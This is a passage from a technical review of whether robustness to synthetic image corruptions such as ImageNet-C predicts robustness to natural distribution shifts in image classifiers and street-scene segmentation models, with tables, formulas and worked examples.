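No corruption predicts all the natural tests, as Taori and colleagues point out, but the differences between corruptions are large. Noise robustness barely predicts robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. It does track robustness on the worst-frame tests, most likely because adversarially trained networks do well on both. These networks probably also explain why fog has a negative coefficient on the worst-frame tests, since Taori and colleagues found that adversarial training makes networks worse on low-contrast images, and the fog formula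 lowers contrast.

Of the single corruptions, robustness to Gaussian and defocus blur correlates most strongly with anchor-frame robustness, on both video sets and in both versions of the corruptions. If the anchor frames are slightly blurrier than ImageNet photographs, this would be a second sign, after the Flickr photographs, that models robust to synthetic blur also tend to be robust to real blur. But nobody measured how blurry the anchor frames are, and the sets are small (1,109 and 2,530 images).

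The coefficients for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet depend on which version of the corruptions is used. With the in-memory versions, the correlation with ObjectNet falls from 0.40 to −0.07 for Gaussian blur and from 0.48 to 0.11 for brightness. The correlation between brightness and ImageNetV2 falls from 0.56 to 0.34. The two versions are supposed to be the same corruption, so differences this large suggest that compression, or small differences in the code, can matter as much as the choice of corruption. Some models also lack results on some tests, so the correlations for the two versions may not cover exactly the same models.

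An earlier study, *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019), reported much stronger correlations on video. It compared 24 models on 11 kinds of image transformation and, according to Taori and colleagues, found correlations near 0.95 between video robustness and accuracy under colour changes such as brightness, hue and saturation. They think clean accuracy inflated the figure, because a better classifier does better on both altered colours and neighbouring frames. They also mention that the earlier study did not use the frames that experts had cleaned.

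### Networks trained on a single corruption

Robustness to brightness or blur might correlate with natural robustness without causing it. The testbed allows a more direct check because it includes ResNet-50s trained on images with one corruption at random severities. The table lists some of these networks, a baseline that appears to match them, and one network trained on four corruptions together (Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression).

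| Corruption in training | Accuracy on clean ImageNet (%) | Average accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1 | 42.1 | −0.36 |
| Brightness | 75.3 | 43.9 | −0.28 |
| Saturation | 74.9 | 42.4 | −0.27 |
| Frost | 73.8 | 42.4 | 0.29 |
| Gaussian noise | 73.0 | 45.6 | 0.21 |
| Fog | 71.8 | 37.9 | −0.83 |
| Motion blur | 67.5 | 38.7 | 1.49 |
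| Zoom blur | 61.3 | 33.3 | 1.22 |
| Defocus blur | 31.9 | 18.2 | 1.30 |
| Four together | 72.7 | 51.8 | 0.05 |

Brightness has the highest correlation with ImageNetV2 of any single corruption, but training on it raised effective robustness by only 0.08 points. This supports Taori and colleagues' view that the correlation isn't causal. They make the same claim about Gaussian blur, but readers can't check it because their listed models include none trained on Gaussian blur (or on snow).

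The networks trained on the other blurs don't fit the claim neatly, since all three have effective robustness above 1.2. Taori and colleagues treat 1.5 points as a notable result for networks trained on Instagram pictures. What spoils the blur results is the loss of clean accuracy. By the definitions given earlier, the change in accuracy on ImageNetV2 is the change in the baseline plus the change in effective robustness:

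$$\tau(f') = \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))\big] + \big[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\big]$$

Training on motion blur raised ρ by 1.85 points but lowered clean accuracy by 8.7 points. Ordinary models lose roughly a point or slightly more on ImageNetV2 for each point of clean accuracy they lose, so this network's ImageNetV2 accuracy must have fallen by about 7 points. The defocus network is barely usable as a classifier. These networks were apparently trained on few or no sharp images, so they are a poor test of training on a sensible mixture of sharp and blurred ones.

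Training on one corruption mostly failed to transfer even to other synthetic corruptions. The network trained on fog and all three trained on blur did worse than the baseline on the average corrupted image. Training on saturation reduced the accuracy lost to saturation changes from 12 points to 1, but reduced the loss on neighbouring video frames only from 19 points to 18.

The anchor frames of YTBB-Robust are the one exception among the natural tests. Training on JPEG compression raised accuracy on them by 6.3 points and effective robustness to 5.4. Training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 4.0 points, pixelation by 2.0, greyscale by 1.8, and all four corruptions together by 5.0. Taori and colleagues offer no explanation. YouTube compresses its videos, so some of the gain may be real transfer from synthetic to everyday compression. However, the gains did not recur consistently on the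 other natural tests, and this set has the least reliable baseline of the four dataset shifts because its categories match ImageNet's poorly.

### One network across the tests

Of Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50s, the one trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix did best on blur. It is also in the testbed, so its results can be compared side by side. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except in the last row.

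| Test | Plain ResNet-50 | With DeepAugment and AugMix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.8 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet-C blurs | 35 | 55 | +20 |
| All synthetic corruptions | 41.6 | 58.3 | +16.7 |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renditions) | 36.1 | 46.8 | +10.7 |
| Real blurry photographs | 41.3 | 48.3 | +7.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.2 | 3.9 | +1.7 |
| ImageNetV2 (effective robustness, points) | −0.77 | −0.08 | +0.69 |

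By the formula above, the change of 0.69 points on ImageNetV2 corresponds to about a third of a point of extra accuracy. Even that gain may depend on which baseline was chosen, because three other ResNet-50s in the testbed with ordinary training have effective robustness of −0.56, −0.36 and +0.31, and the augmented network falls within the range of such networks. Taori and colleagues found no effective robustness for the augmented network on ObjectNet either. On the anchor frames of the video sets, its effective robustness was comparable to that of the network trained on four corruptions.

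The same training therefore improved performance by 17 points on synthetic corruptions and 7 on real blur, but barely at all on ImageNetV2. Hendrycks and colleagues and Taori and colleagues could agree on all these measurements and still draw different conclusions, the former citing real blur as evidence of transfer and the latter citing ImageNetV2 as evidence against it.

A model can also be more robust to a natural shift without being more resistant to corruptions. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes has an effective robustness of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, the best result among the more accurate models. Its average accuracy on corrupted images is 47.3%, about the same as the 46.7% of DenseNet-169, an ordinary network with similar clean accuracy.

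### Artworks, storefronts and clothing

Hendrycks and colleagues based a second argument on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons, sculptures, toys and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. A plain ResNet-50 mislabels 63.9% of them, compared with 7.9% of ImageNet photographs from the same classes. AugMix lowered the error to 58.9%, DeepAugment to 57.8% and the two together to 53.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues called this clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness interventions cannot help with natural shifts.

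They were replying to an early version of the Taori study, which had results only for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. The final version added ImageNet-R and largely confirmed the finding. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix gave an effective robustness of 10.2 points for the ResNet-50 and 11.2 for a larger network, a ResNeXt-101.

They also found that other methods did better by some measures. An adversarially trained network reached an effective robustness of 22.7 points and gained 5.7 points of accuracy, and networks trained on much larger collections reached an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. But Instagram contains plenty of artwork, so ImageNet-R may not be much of a shift for networks trained on Instagram pictures.

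How closely corruption robustness tracks robustness on ImageNet-R depends heavily on which models are included. The correlation is only 0.35 across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 within the group that Taori and colleagues label "other robustness intervention", which excludes adversarially trained networks and those trained on more data. The second figure is more relevant to a team choosing among augmentation methods, and it suggests that ImageNet-C scores would have been a fairly good guide to performance on artworks.

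Hendrycks and colleagues found no such benefit on two further datasets. One of these, StreetView StoreFronts, contains pictures of shops and other businesses in 20 classes. The researchers trained networks on 200,000 pictures taken in the US, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a new camera system, then tested them on pictures that differed in country, year or camera, one at a time. The table gives error rates in per cent for DeepAugment and AugMix, which they did not test in combination here.

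| Test pictures | Plain ResNet-50 | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as in training | 27.2 | 26.6 | 30.5 |
| Old camera | 28.6 | 28.0 | 31.2 |
| Taken in 2017 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 30.2 |
| Taken in 2018 | 28.3 | 27.7 | 31.3 |
| Taken in France | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 |

The old camera is the closest of these shifts to a real corruption, but it raised the plain network's error rate by only 1.4 points, so augmentation had little damage to repair. French shops doubled the error rate, and no augmentation helped much. DeepAugment made the network worse throughout, including on pictures from the same source as its training images. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar architecture and storefront designs are a different kind of problem from unfamiliar textures, which seems right, since neither augmentation method would teach a network what a French pharmacy looks like.

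DeepFashion Remixed tests whether networks can name the items of clothing in a picture. The test sets change the item's apparent size, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. Hendrycks and colleagues scored the networks by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 for tasks with several correct labels per image. The plain ResNet-50 fell from 77.6 under training conditions to an average of 55.1 under changed ones. AugMix raised the average under changed conditions to 57.3, and DeepAugment raised it to 56.3. Both methods raised the score under training conditions by more, so they made the network slightly better at naming clothes in general but widened the gap between training and changed conditions.

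### What a near-zero correlation leaves open

None of these sets isolates real fog, snow or sensor noise. Some of the photographs may well contain them, but each network's score also includes thousands of clear pictures. A network could be excellent in real fog without scoring noticeably higher on ImageNetV2, so the low correlations aren't evidence that robustness to synthetic fog doesn't carry over to real fog.

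Robustness methods can also explain little of the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2. For the standard models, clean accuracy predicts it almost perfectly (r² rounds to 1.00), and nearly every model in the testbed lies within about two points of the trend line. Ordinary networks should all have an effective robustness of about zero, but they differ by almost as much. A wide version of ResNet-101 has −0.87 and GoogLeNet has +1.01. When much of the spread in a measure is unrelated to robustness interventions, its correlation with other measures will tend to be low.

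ImageNet-C scores and accuracy on natural test sets are still related, because both improve with clean accuracy. A team that chose the model with the best ImageNet-C score would often get a good one for ImageNetV2 too, but it could have done about as well by using ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Studies that measure robustness by the plain accuracy drop, without correcting for clean accuracy, have found higher correlations.

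The study is still good evidence that average accuracy on ImageNet-C's synthetic corruptions doesn't measure a classifier's general robustness to changes in its photographs. The storefront and clothing results also support this. ImageNet-C is a defensible proxy for robustness to blur and perhaps to artworks, but not to photographs of French shops.

### Classifiers trained on web-scale collections

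In 2020, training on more data was the only method that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. The best model in the testbed dropped 7.5 points in accuracy on ImageNetV2, where the trend predicted a drop of 8.6. More data didn't always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. When Taori and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of ImageNet, with as little as 1/32 of the images, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

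OpenAI's CLIP soon improved on these results. CLIP learns from a very large collection of web images with accompanying text, and can classify ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, tested it on seven natural shifts. CLIP models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by up to 75%.

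Later work traced most of the improvement to the training images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that CLIP models trained on captioned ImageNet images were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) likewise attributes CLIP's robustness to the diversity of its training collection rather than to the collection's size or the use of language. CLIP's advantage shrinks with further training on ImageNet, but *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that it remained significant for almost all of the original training collections.

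Web-scale training creates a new difficulty for comparing synthetic and real corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a public collection of web images, and easily found pictures resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. A classifier trained on such a collection has already been exposed to real blur and real compression. If it does well on synthetic blur, that may be because it learned from real blur, whereas the 2020 studies considered transfer from synthetic corruptions to real ones. Such training would also make synthetic and real scores more likely to agree, without showing that the classifier could handle a corruption absent from its training data.

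Li and colleagues also found that recent models' scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, so the benchmark no longer separates them well. Their replacement uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures, and the models' scores on it differ much more. That may make it a better test of how classifiers handle unfamiliar images, but it is even less direct evidence of how they handle fog or camera shake.

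Other recent results are also evidence against a single robustness score. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), which applies shifts at graded strengths, the ranking of models varied from one shift to another. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was more accurate on clean images than DeiT3, a well-trained transformer, but less robust. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models did well on controlled datasets but were often less effective on real-world ones.

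Researchers still use the older natural test sets. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) measures robustness on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and a set of sketches. It defines effective robustness as accuracy on the shifted images divided by accuracy on clean images, so its figures aren't comparable with those of Taori and colleagues. A limited search found no study that repeated the 204-model correlation analysis on web-trained classifiers, and the figure of 0.24 describes networks from 2020 and earlier.

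## How the choice of corruptions and of measure changes the correlation

Taori and colleagues found that some synthetic corruptions predicted natural shifts much better than others, so a different selection might predict them better than ImageNet-C does. Benchmark designers have mostly picked corruptions by judgement. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, objected that a benchmark built this way can count one kind of robustness several times and leave out others. ImageNet-C, for example, contains four blurs but only one change of brightness. They proposed a way to measure how much two corruptions overlap in what they test.

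### The overlapping score

The method needs three copies of the same network. One trains only on clean images, the second (m₁) also trains on images with corruption c₁, and the third (m₂) on images with corruption c₂. The researchers then test all three on clean images and on both kinds of corrupted image. They define a network's robustness R to a corruption as a ratio of accuracies:

$$R_c^m = \frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

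Training on c₂ should protect a network against c₂ about as well as any training can, so the gain of m₂ over the standard network sets the scale. The question is what share of this gain m₁ achieves without having seen c₂. The overlapping score averages that share with the matching one for m₂ on c₁, and replaces a negative average with zero:

$$O_{c_1,c_2} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1} - R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2} - R_{c_2}^{\text{standard}}} + \frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2} - R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1} - R_{c_1}^{\text{standard}}}\right)\right\}$$

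Here is an example with invented accuracies, in per cent.

| Network | Clean images | Defocus blur | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| Trained on defocus blur | 80 | 72 | 60 |
| Trained on motion blur | 80 | 56 | 68 |

On motion blur, R is 0.60 for the standard network, 0.75 for the one trained on defocus and 0.85 for the one trained on motion blur. Training on defocus thus raises R by 0.15, which is 60% of the 0.25 gained by training on motion blur itself. On defocus, training on motion blur raises R by 0.20, which is 50% of the 0.40 gained by training on defocus itself. The overlapping score is the average of these two fractions, 0.55.

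A corruption scores 1 with itself. Two corruptions score 0 if training on either one has no effect on robustness to the other or reduces it, because the score is cut off at zero. Averaging the two directions can also hide a difference between them. If training on c₁ protected fully against c₂ but training on c₂ had no effect on robustness to c₁, the score would be 0.5, the same as if each gave half protection against the other.

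### Overlap within ImageNet-C

Laugros and colleagues computed the score for all pairs of ImageNet-C corruptions, using a tenth of ImageNet's classes. They corrupted half of the images in each training batch and left the rest clean, a more sensible mix than the 204-model study apparently used for its blur-trained networks. A ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 gave very similar scores. The researchers took this to mean that overlap doesn't depend on the architecture, but two convolutional networks are weak evidence for that.

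The three noises overlapped strongly. Blurs, noises, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped significantly.

If many corruptions in a benchmark overlap, a method that helps with one of them scores better on all of them. To check whether this happens, Laugros and colleagues split ImageNet-C into two sets. The first contains the eight corruptions with the most overlap (three noises, four blurs and pixelation), and the second the other seven. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with four networks known to do well on ImageNet-C. One of these, ANT, trains on noise that a second network learns to make as harmful as possible. The table gives corruption errors (lower is better). The column for all fifteen corruptions is the weighted average of the two sets.

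| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | All fifteen | Border | Obstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 | 77 | 53 | 63 |
| Style transfer | 71 | 68 | 70 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 66 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 64 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 61 | 60 | 72 |

All four networks improved more on the first set than on the second, usually about twice as much. ANT improved by 21 points on the first but only 5 on the second. The choice of corruptions can also reverse a ranking, since ANT beats AugMix on the full benchmark but loses to it on the second set.

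Laugros and colleagues call the pattern a direct consequence of ImageNet-C's imbalance, because the designers of AugMix, ANT and DeepAugment used the benchmark as their reference. This is probably only part of the explanation, since style transfer shows the same two-to-one pattern and Laugros and colleagues don't include it among the methods designed for common corruptions. Blur and noise may also be easier to fix with data augmentation than fog or low contrast.

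The last two columns give results for corruptions that had no overlap with any in ImageNet-C. "Border" paints a frame 10 to 45 pixels thick around the image in a single random shade, and "obstruction" covers a random square of 50 to 120 pixels a side. On images 224 pixels wide, the thickest frame hides 64% of the picture and the largest square 29%. Style transfer, ANT and DeepAugment all made the network worse on both. DeepAugment scored best of the five on ImageNet-C but worst on both new corruptions.

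AugMix did slightly better than the standard network on borders, but this may have little to do with robustness. Laugros and colleagues say corruption error is useful for comparing networks with different clean error rates, but it also rewards better performance on clean images.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie reached a similar conclusion using a different method in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). They measured the perceptual similarity between training augmentations and test corruptions, and found that recent augmentation methods lost much of their benefit on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. A good ImageNet-C score therefore doesn't guarantee robustness even to other synthetic corruptions.

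### Forty corruptions in six categories

The same team then extended the approach to 40 synthetic corruptions in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), which also contrasted the findings on real blur with those on natural shifts. They used overlap to sort the corruptions into six categories, including one for blurs. Robustness to two corruptions from the same category correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.10 for two from different categories.

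The 0.10 is surprising because synthetic weather predicted the networks' performance on real blurry photographs about as well as synthetic blur did. Weather probably predicted it that well because most of those ten classifiers had improvements that help with many corruptions at once. Synthetic blur may still be a better guide to real blur than synthetic fog is.

The researchers identified three properties that matter when building a benchmark: how many categories it covers, how evenly it covers them and how many corruptions it contains. The two average correlations are enough to see roughly why. Suppose every pair within a category correlates at exactly 0.67 and every other pair at 0.10, and that scores on each corruption vary equally across models. The average score on a benchmark then correlates with a corruption outside it at

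$$r = \frac{\bar r_{\text{new}}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{\text{all}}}}$$

where the numerator is the new corruption's average correlation with those in the benchmark, and the value under the root is the average correlation among the benchmark's own corruptions, counting each one's correlation of 1 with itself. Averaging r over the six categories the new corruption might belong to gives the following values.

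| Benchmark | Correlation with a new corruption |
|---|---|
| Six corruptions, all from one category | 0.23 |
| Six corruptions, three from each of two categories | 0.29 |
| Six corruptions, one from each category | 0.39 |
| Twelve corruptions, seven from one category and one from each of the others | 0.33 |
| Twelve corruptions, two from each category | 0.41 |
| Any number, evenly spread over the six | At most 0.44 |

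Under these assumptions, coverage matters most, then balance, and size adds little once a benchmark covers all six categories. Even a benchmark of unlimited size predicts a single new corruption only moderately well. A team that expects mainly blur would do better with a benchmark of blurs, since a set of six would correlate with a seventh at 0.79.

The researchers used their three properties to build a new benchmark, ImageNet-Syn2Nat, to predict robustness to natural shifts. They compared it with ImageNet-C and with ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich's second benchmark, which tests whether a network's predictions stay the same under small perturbations. The comparison used 21 models and five natural test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

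None of the five is a collection of real corruptions. ImageNet-Syn2Nat could therefore be better at predicting performance on drawings or unusual viewpoints without being any better at predicting performance on real fog or camera shake.

### A correlation of 0.86 and one of 0.24

In this comparison, robustness on ImageNet-C and on ImageNetV2 correlate at about 0.86, whereas Taori and colleagues reported 0.24 for almost the same pair of tests. Chance can't account for the gap. With 21 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.86 is roughly 0.68 to 0.94, while the margin of error around 0.24 extends only to about 0.4.

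The most obvious difference is the measure. The 0.86 compares accuracy drops and the 0.24 compares effective robustness. Rearranging the definition of effective robustness shows how they are related:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}_1 - \mathrm{acc}_2}_{\text{accuracy drop}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}_1 - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1)}_{\text{depends only on clean accuracy}} - \underbrace{\rho}_{\text{effective robustness}}$$

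Clean accuracy completely determines one part of the drop but not the other. If the part it determines shrinks on both tests as networks improve, the drops will correlate even if the values of ρ are unrelated.

Five imaginary networks illustrate this. Suppose that an ordinary network with 60% clean accuracy gets 30% of the corrupted images and 46% of the new photographs right, and that each extra point of clean accuracy adds 1.4 points on corrupted images and 1.2 points on new photographs. The invented numbers below include small deviations from these trends. Accuracies are in per cent, and drops and effective robustness are in points.

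| Clean accuracy | Accuracy, corrupted | Accuracy, new photographs | Drop, corrupted | Drop, new photographs | ρ, corrupted | ρ, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 31 | 45.5 | 29 | 14.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| 65 | 36.5 | 53 | 28.5 | 12 | −0.5 | +1 |
| 70 | 43 | 58 | 27 | 12 | −1 | 0 |
| 75 | 50.5 | 63 | 24.5 | 12 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 80 | 59 | 70.5 | 21 | 9.5 | +1 | +0.5 |

The accuracy drops on corrupted images and on new photographs correlate at 0.86 because both get smaller as the networks get better. The effective robustness scores correlate at 0, so networks that are unusually good on corrupted images are no more likely than others to be unusually good on new photographs.

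This only works if the trends are steep enough. When ordinary networks gain exactly one point on a test for each point of clean accuracy, the drop from clean accuracy to test accuracy stays constant, so clean accuracy can't create a correlation. If they gain more than a point on one test and less than a point on the other, clean accuracy makes the correlation negative.

The evidence on the actual slopes is mixed. Ordinary networks gain a point or slightly more on ImageNetV2 for each point they gain on the original ImageNet test set. On synthetic corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative corruption robustness between AlexNet and the ResNets, which suggests a slope near one over that range. The slope may be much steeper among newer networks. ResNet-152's error rate was 2.2 points lower than ResNet-50's on clean images and about 7 points lower on synthetic blur.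 The 21 models, from ResNet-18 to ResNeXt-101, probably fall in the range where both drops shrink as networks improve, but this is an inference from a few networks.

### Differences between the two sets of models

The measure may not explain the whole gap, because the two studies also used different models. The 0.24 comes from about 120 non-standard models, including some trained adversarially and some trained on extra data.

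Such choices can change the correlation a lot. Leaving out those two groups raised Taori and colleagues' correlation on artistic renditions from 0.35 to 0.76, with the measure unchanged. That rise is about two thirds as large as the gap between 0.24 and 0.86.

Sampling noise in the ImageNetV2 scores is a less likely explanation. The test set has 10,000 images, so a network with 65% accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. If effective robustness varies by about one point from network to network, noise accounts for roughly a quarter of its variance. Correcting for this noise would raise the correlation only from 0.24 to about 0.27.

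A direct test would calculate both measures for the same models. If the correlation across the 21 models stayed high after subtracting the trend in clean accuracy, the choice of models would explain most of the difference. If it fell sharply, the choice of measure would explain the difference. The study would also need a baseline from many ordinary networks, because a trend fitted to only a handful would be uncertain.

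### What each measure is good for

The accuracy drop is useful to a company that has tested a classifier on clean photographs and wants to know how far its accuracy will fall in use. The company doesn't need to know whether a small drop comes from a special training method or from a network that is good in general. The drop is also easy to calculate, as it needs two accuracies and no baseline.

Effective robustness is the better measure for deciding whether a method such as AugMix does anything that a larger ordinary network wouldn't, because it separates gains in robustness from gains in clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that better performance on clean images often explained what earlier work had presented as a gain in robustness. Changing the architecture, for example, brought little beyond what the higher clean accuracy predicted.

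The correction can remove too much, though. A network may do better on both clean and foggy photographs because it has learned to rely on an object's shape, which fog obscures less than it obscures fine texture. Its resistance to fog would be real, but if ordinary networks acquire the same ability as they improve, the baseline already includes it and ρ stays at zero. A low correlation between ρ scores therefore doesn't mean that synthetic tests are useless for choosing a model.

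For that purpose, accuracy on the degraded images is usually more informative than either measure. In the invented table, the first and last networks have the same effective robustness on corrupted images, but one gets 31% of them right and the other 59%.

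## Synthetic weather, darkness and camera faults compared with real ones

Of the test sets described so far, only the blurry Flickr photographs were collected because they had a real corruption. Later studies have compared models on real weather, darkness and bad camera settings. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison, using street scenes. They tested the same models on synthetic and real versions of conditions including fog and snow, and concluded, with qualifications, that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones.

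### Street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness

The models perform semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel a class such as road, car or pedestrian. All were trained on Cityscapes, which contains 5,000 street images taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. For the synthetic test, the researchers applied ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to the 500 Cityscapes validation images, using only severity 3 because Michaelis and colleagues (2019) had found severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong. The real test used ACDC (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), which shows similar places in fog, rain and snow, and at night.

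The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, it compares the pixels that the model gave that class with the pixels that really belong to it:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{pixels in both sets}}{\text{pixels in at least one of them}}$$

If a road covers 100 pixels and the model marks 110 as road, 90 of them correctly, the two areas together cover 120 pixels, so the IoU is 90/120, or 0.75. The mIoU is the average IoU over all classes.

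Agnihotri and colleagues list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) trained on Cityscapes, from UNet (2015) to InternImage (2023). They don't state how many they used to calculate the correlations. Some combinations appear twice in their plots of Cityscapes scores, once for each of two crop sizes, so the correlations may include more than 26 points, but the extra points would not be independent.

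The table gives their Pearson correlations, and the last two columns are calculated from these. The intervals assume 26 independent models. The final column gives the chance that whichever of two models scores better on the synthetic test also scores better on the real one, if both sets of scores follow bell curves.

| Synthetic test | Real test | r | 95% interval | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
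| Mean of all 15 corruptions | ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 77% |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 83% |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 | 74% |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 | 61% |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 | 59% |

A model's worst score over the 15 corruptions correlated with its ACDC score slightly more strongly than its mean score did. The result also doesn't depend much on using mIoU as the metric. The correlations were 0.782 to 0.858 with accuracy averaged over classes and 0.688 to 0.767 with accuracy over all pixels.

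Synthetic snow did best, although it looks quite different from real snow. Synthetic fog did poorly, and synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did (0.680 against 0.349). If scores on synthetic frost and synthetic fog correlate at about 0.5 (a guess, since the study doesn't report this), that difference is right at the conventional threshold of statistical significance, so it may be partly luck. Agnihotri and colleagues also give no figures for how the other 13 corruptions relate to real fog. Several of them could predict performance in it as well as frost does, in which case the unusual result would be synthetic fog's low score.

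### How reliable a proxy?

Choosing between two models by their mean synthetic score would pick the one that does better on ACDC about three times in four. That is useful for narrowing down a list of candidates but hardly enough for approving a driving system. For real fog or darkness, choosing by the matching synthetic corruption would do only a little better than chance. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the strong mean correlation that researchers need not photograph bad conditions.

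They are more careful elsewhere, limiting the claim to relative comparisons in one caption and conceding that synthetic corruptions are not reliable for every type of corruption. The limit to relative comparisons matters because a correlation doesn't measure how far a model's score will fall. Two models could both lose 10 points in synthetic snow and 30 in real snow without lowering the correlation.

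It is also not quite clear what each coefficient compares. The study's captions pair synthetic fog with real fog, and synthetic brightness with real night. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group, repeats the finding but describes the brightness, snow and fog plots as comparisons with ACDC as a whole. If this is also true of the original plots, 0.349 measures how well synthetic fog predicts performance over a mixture of fog, rain, snow and night, and the low figure would be much less surprising.

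### Model quality as an alternative explanation

The correlations use absolute scores, and the models range from decade-old designs to much stronger recent ones, so general quality may account for much of the agreement. To remove this effect, one would calculate the partial correlation, which is the correlation left after subtracting what clean mIoU predicts:

$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{r_{sr} - r_{sc}\,r_{rc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sc}^2)(1 - r_{rc}^2)}}$$

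Here s is the synthetic score, r the real score and c the clean score. The researchers published the scores as points in scatter plots but did not report how s and r each correlate with clean mIoU, so the table uses some possible values, on the assumption that the two correlations are equal.

| Correlation of clean mIoU with each test | Left of 0.759 (all corruptions) | Left of 0.867 (snow) |
|---|---|---|
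| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | −0.27 | 0.30 |

The mean correlation would vanish if clean mIoU correlated with both tests at about 0.87. The snow result is harder to explain away.

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* covers 76 segmentation models but doesn't show which row is closest. It reports "some correlation" between clean performance and the worst score under synthetic corruption in its text, but a strong correlation in its summary table. Both descriptions are based on plots, and neither is about ACDC. The benchmark's evaluations are public, so someone could probably use them to calculate which row is closest.

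Segmentation models' scores on synthetic brightness correlated with their performance at night at only 0.270. Classifiers usually cope well with synthetic brightness, and if segmentation models do too, their brightness scores should be close to their clean scores. A good clean score therefore doesn't seem to predict a good score at night, which makes general quality a less likely explanation for the other correlations, at least those involving darkness. Nobody has published a direct check of this.

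Even after correcting for clean mIoU, a difference between families of models could produce much of the correlation. According to *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, models with transformer backbones do much better than convolutional ones on synthetic corruptions, but only slightly better on clean images. The paper classes InternImage as a transformer, although it is built on a form of convolution. On that basis, 14 of the 26 Cityscapes models are transformers and 12 are convolutional networks. If the two groups differed by two within-group standard deviations on both tests, and the scores on the two tests were unrelated within each group, the correlation over all the models would still be about 0.5. A team could then rely on synthetic tests to choose a transformer over an old ResNet, but not to choose between two transformers, which is the more likely decision.

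The ranking may also depend on what the images show. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found that the worst scores under synthetic corruption on Cityscapes correlated only weakly with those on ADE20K, a more varied dataset with 150 classes, although the clean scores agreed closely. So even if results under synthetic and real weather matched perfectly on street scenes, they might not match on other scenes.

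### Conditions that ACDC leaves out

ACDC has no images selected for blur, so the study can't show whether synthetic blur is a better or worse proxy than synthetic weather. Comparing the study's coefficients with the 0.94 for blur in the Flickr study wouldn't help, because the models, task and measure all differ.

Rain and night, two of ACDC's four conditions, also lack a proper counterpart among the 15 corruptions. None imitates rain, and the one used for night is brightness, which only lightens images. Its low correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether a good simulation of darkness would work. *3D Common Corruptions* includes a low-light corruption and a fog that accounts for distance. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to add these corruptions, which would make the test much fairer.

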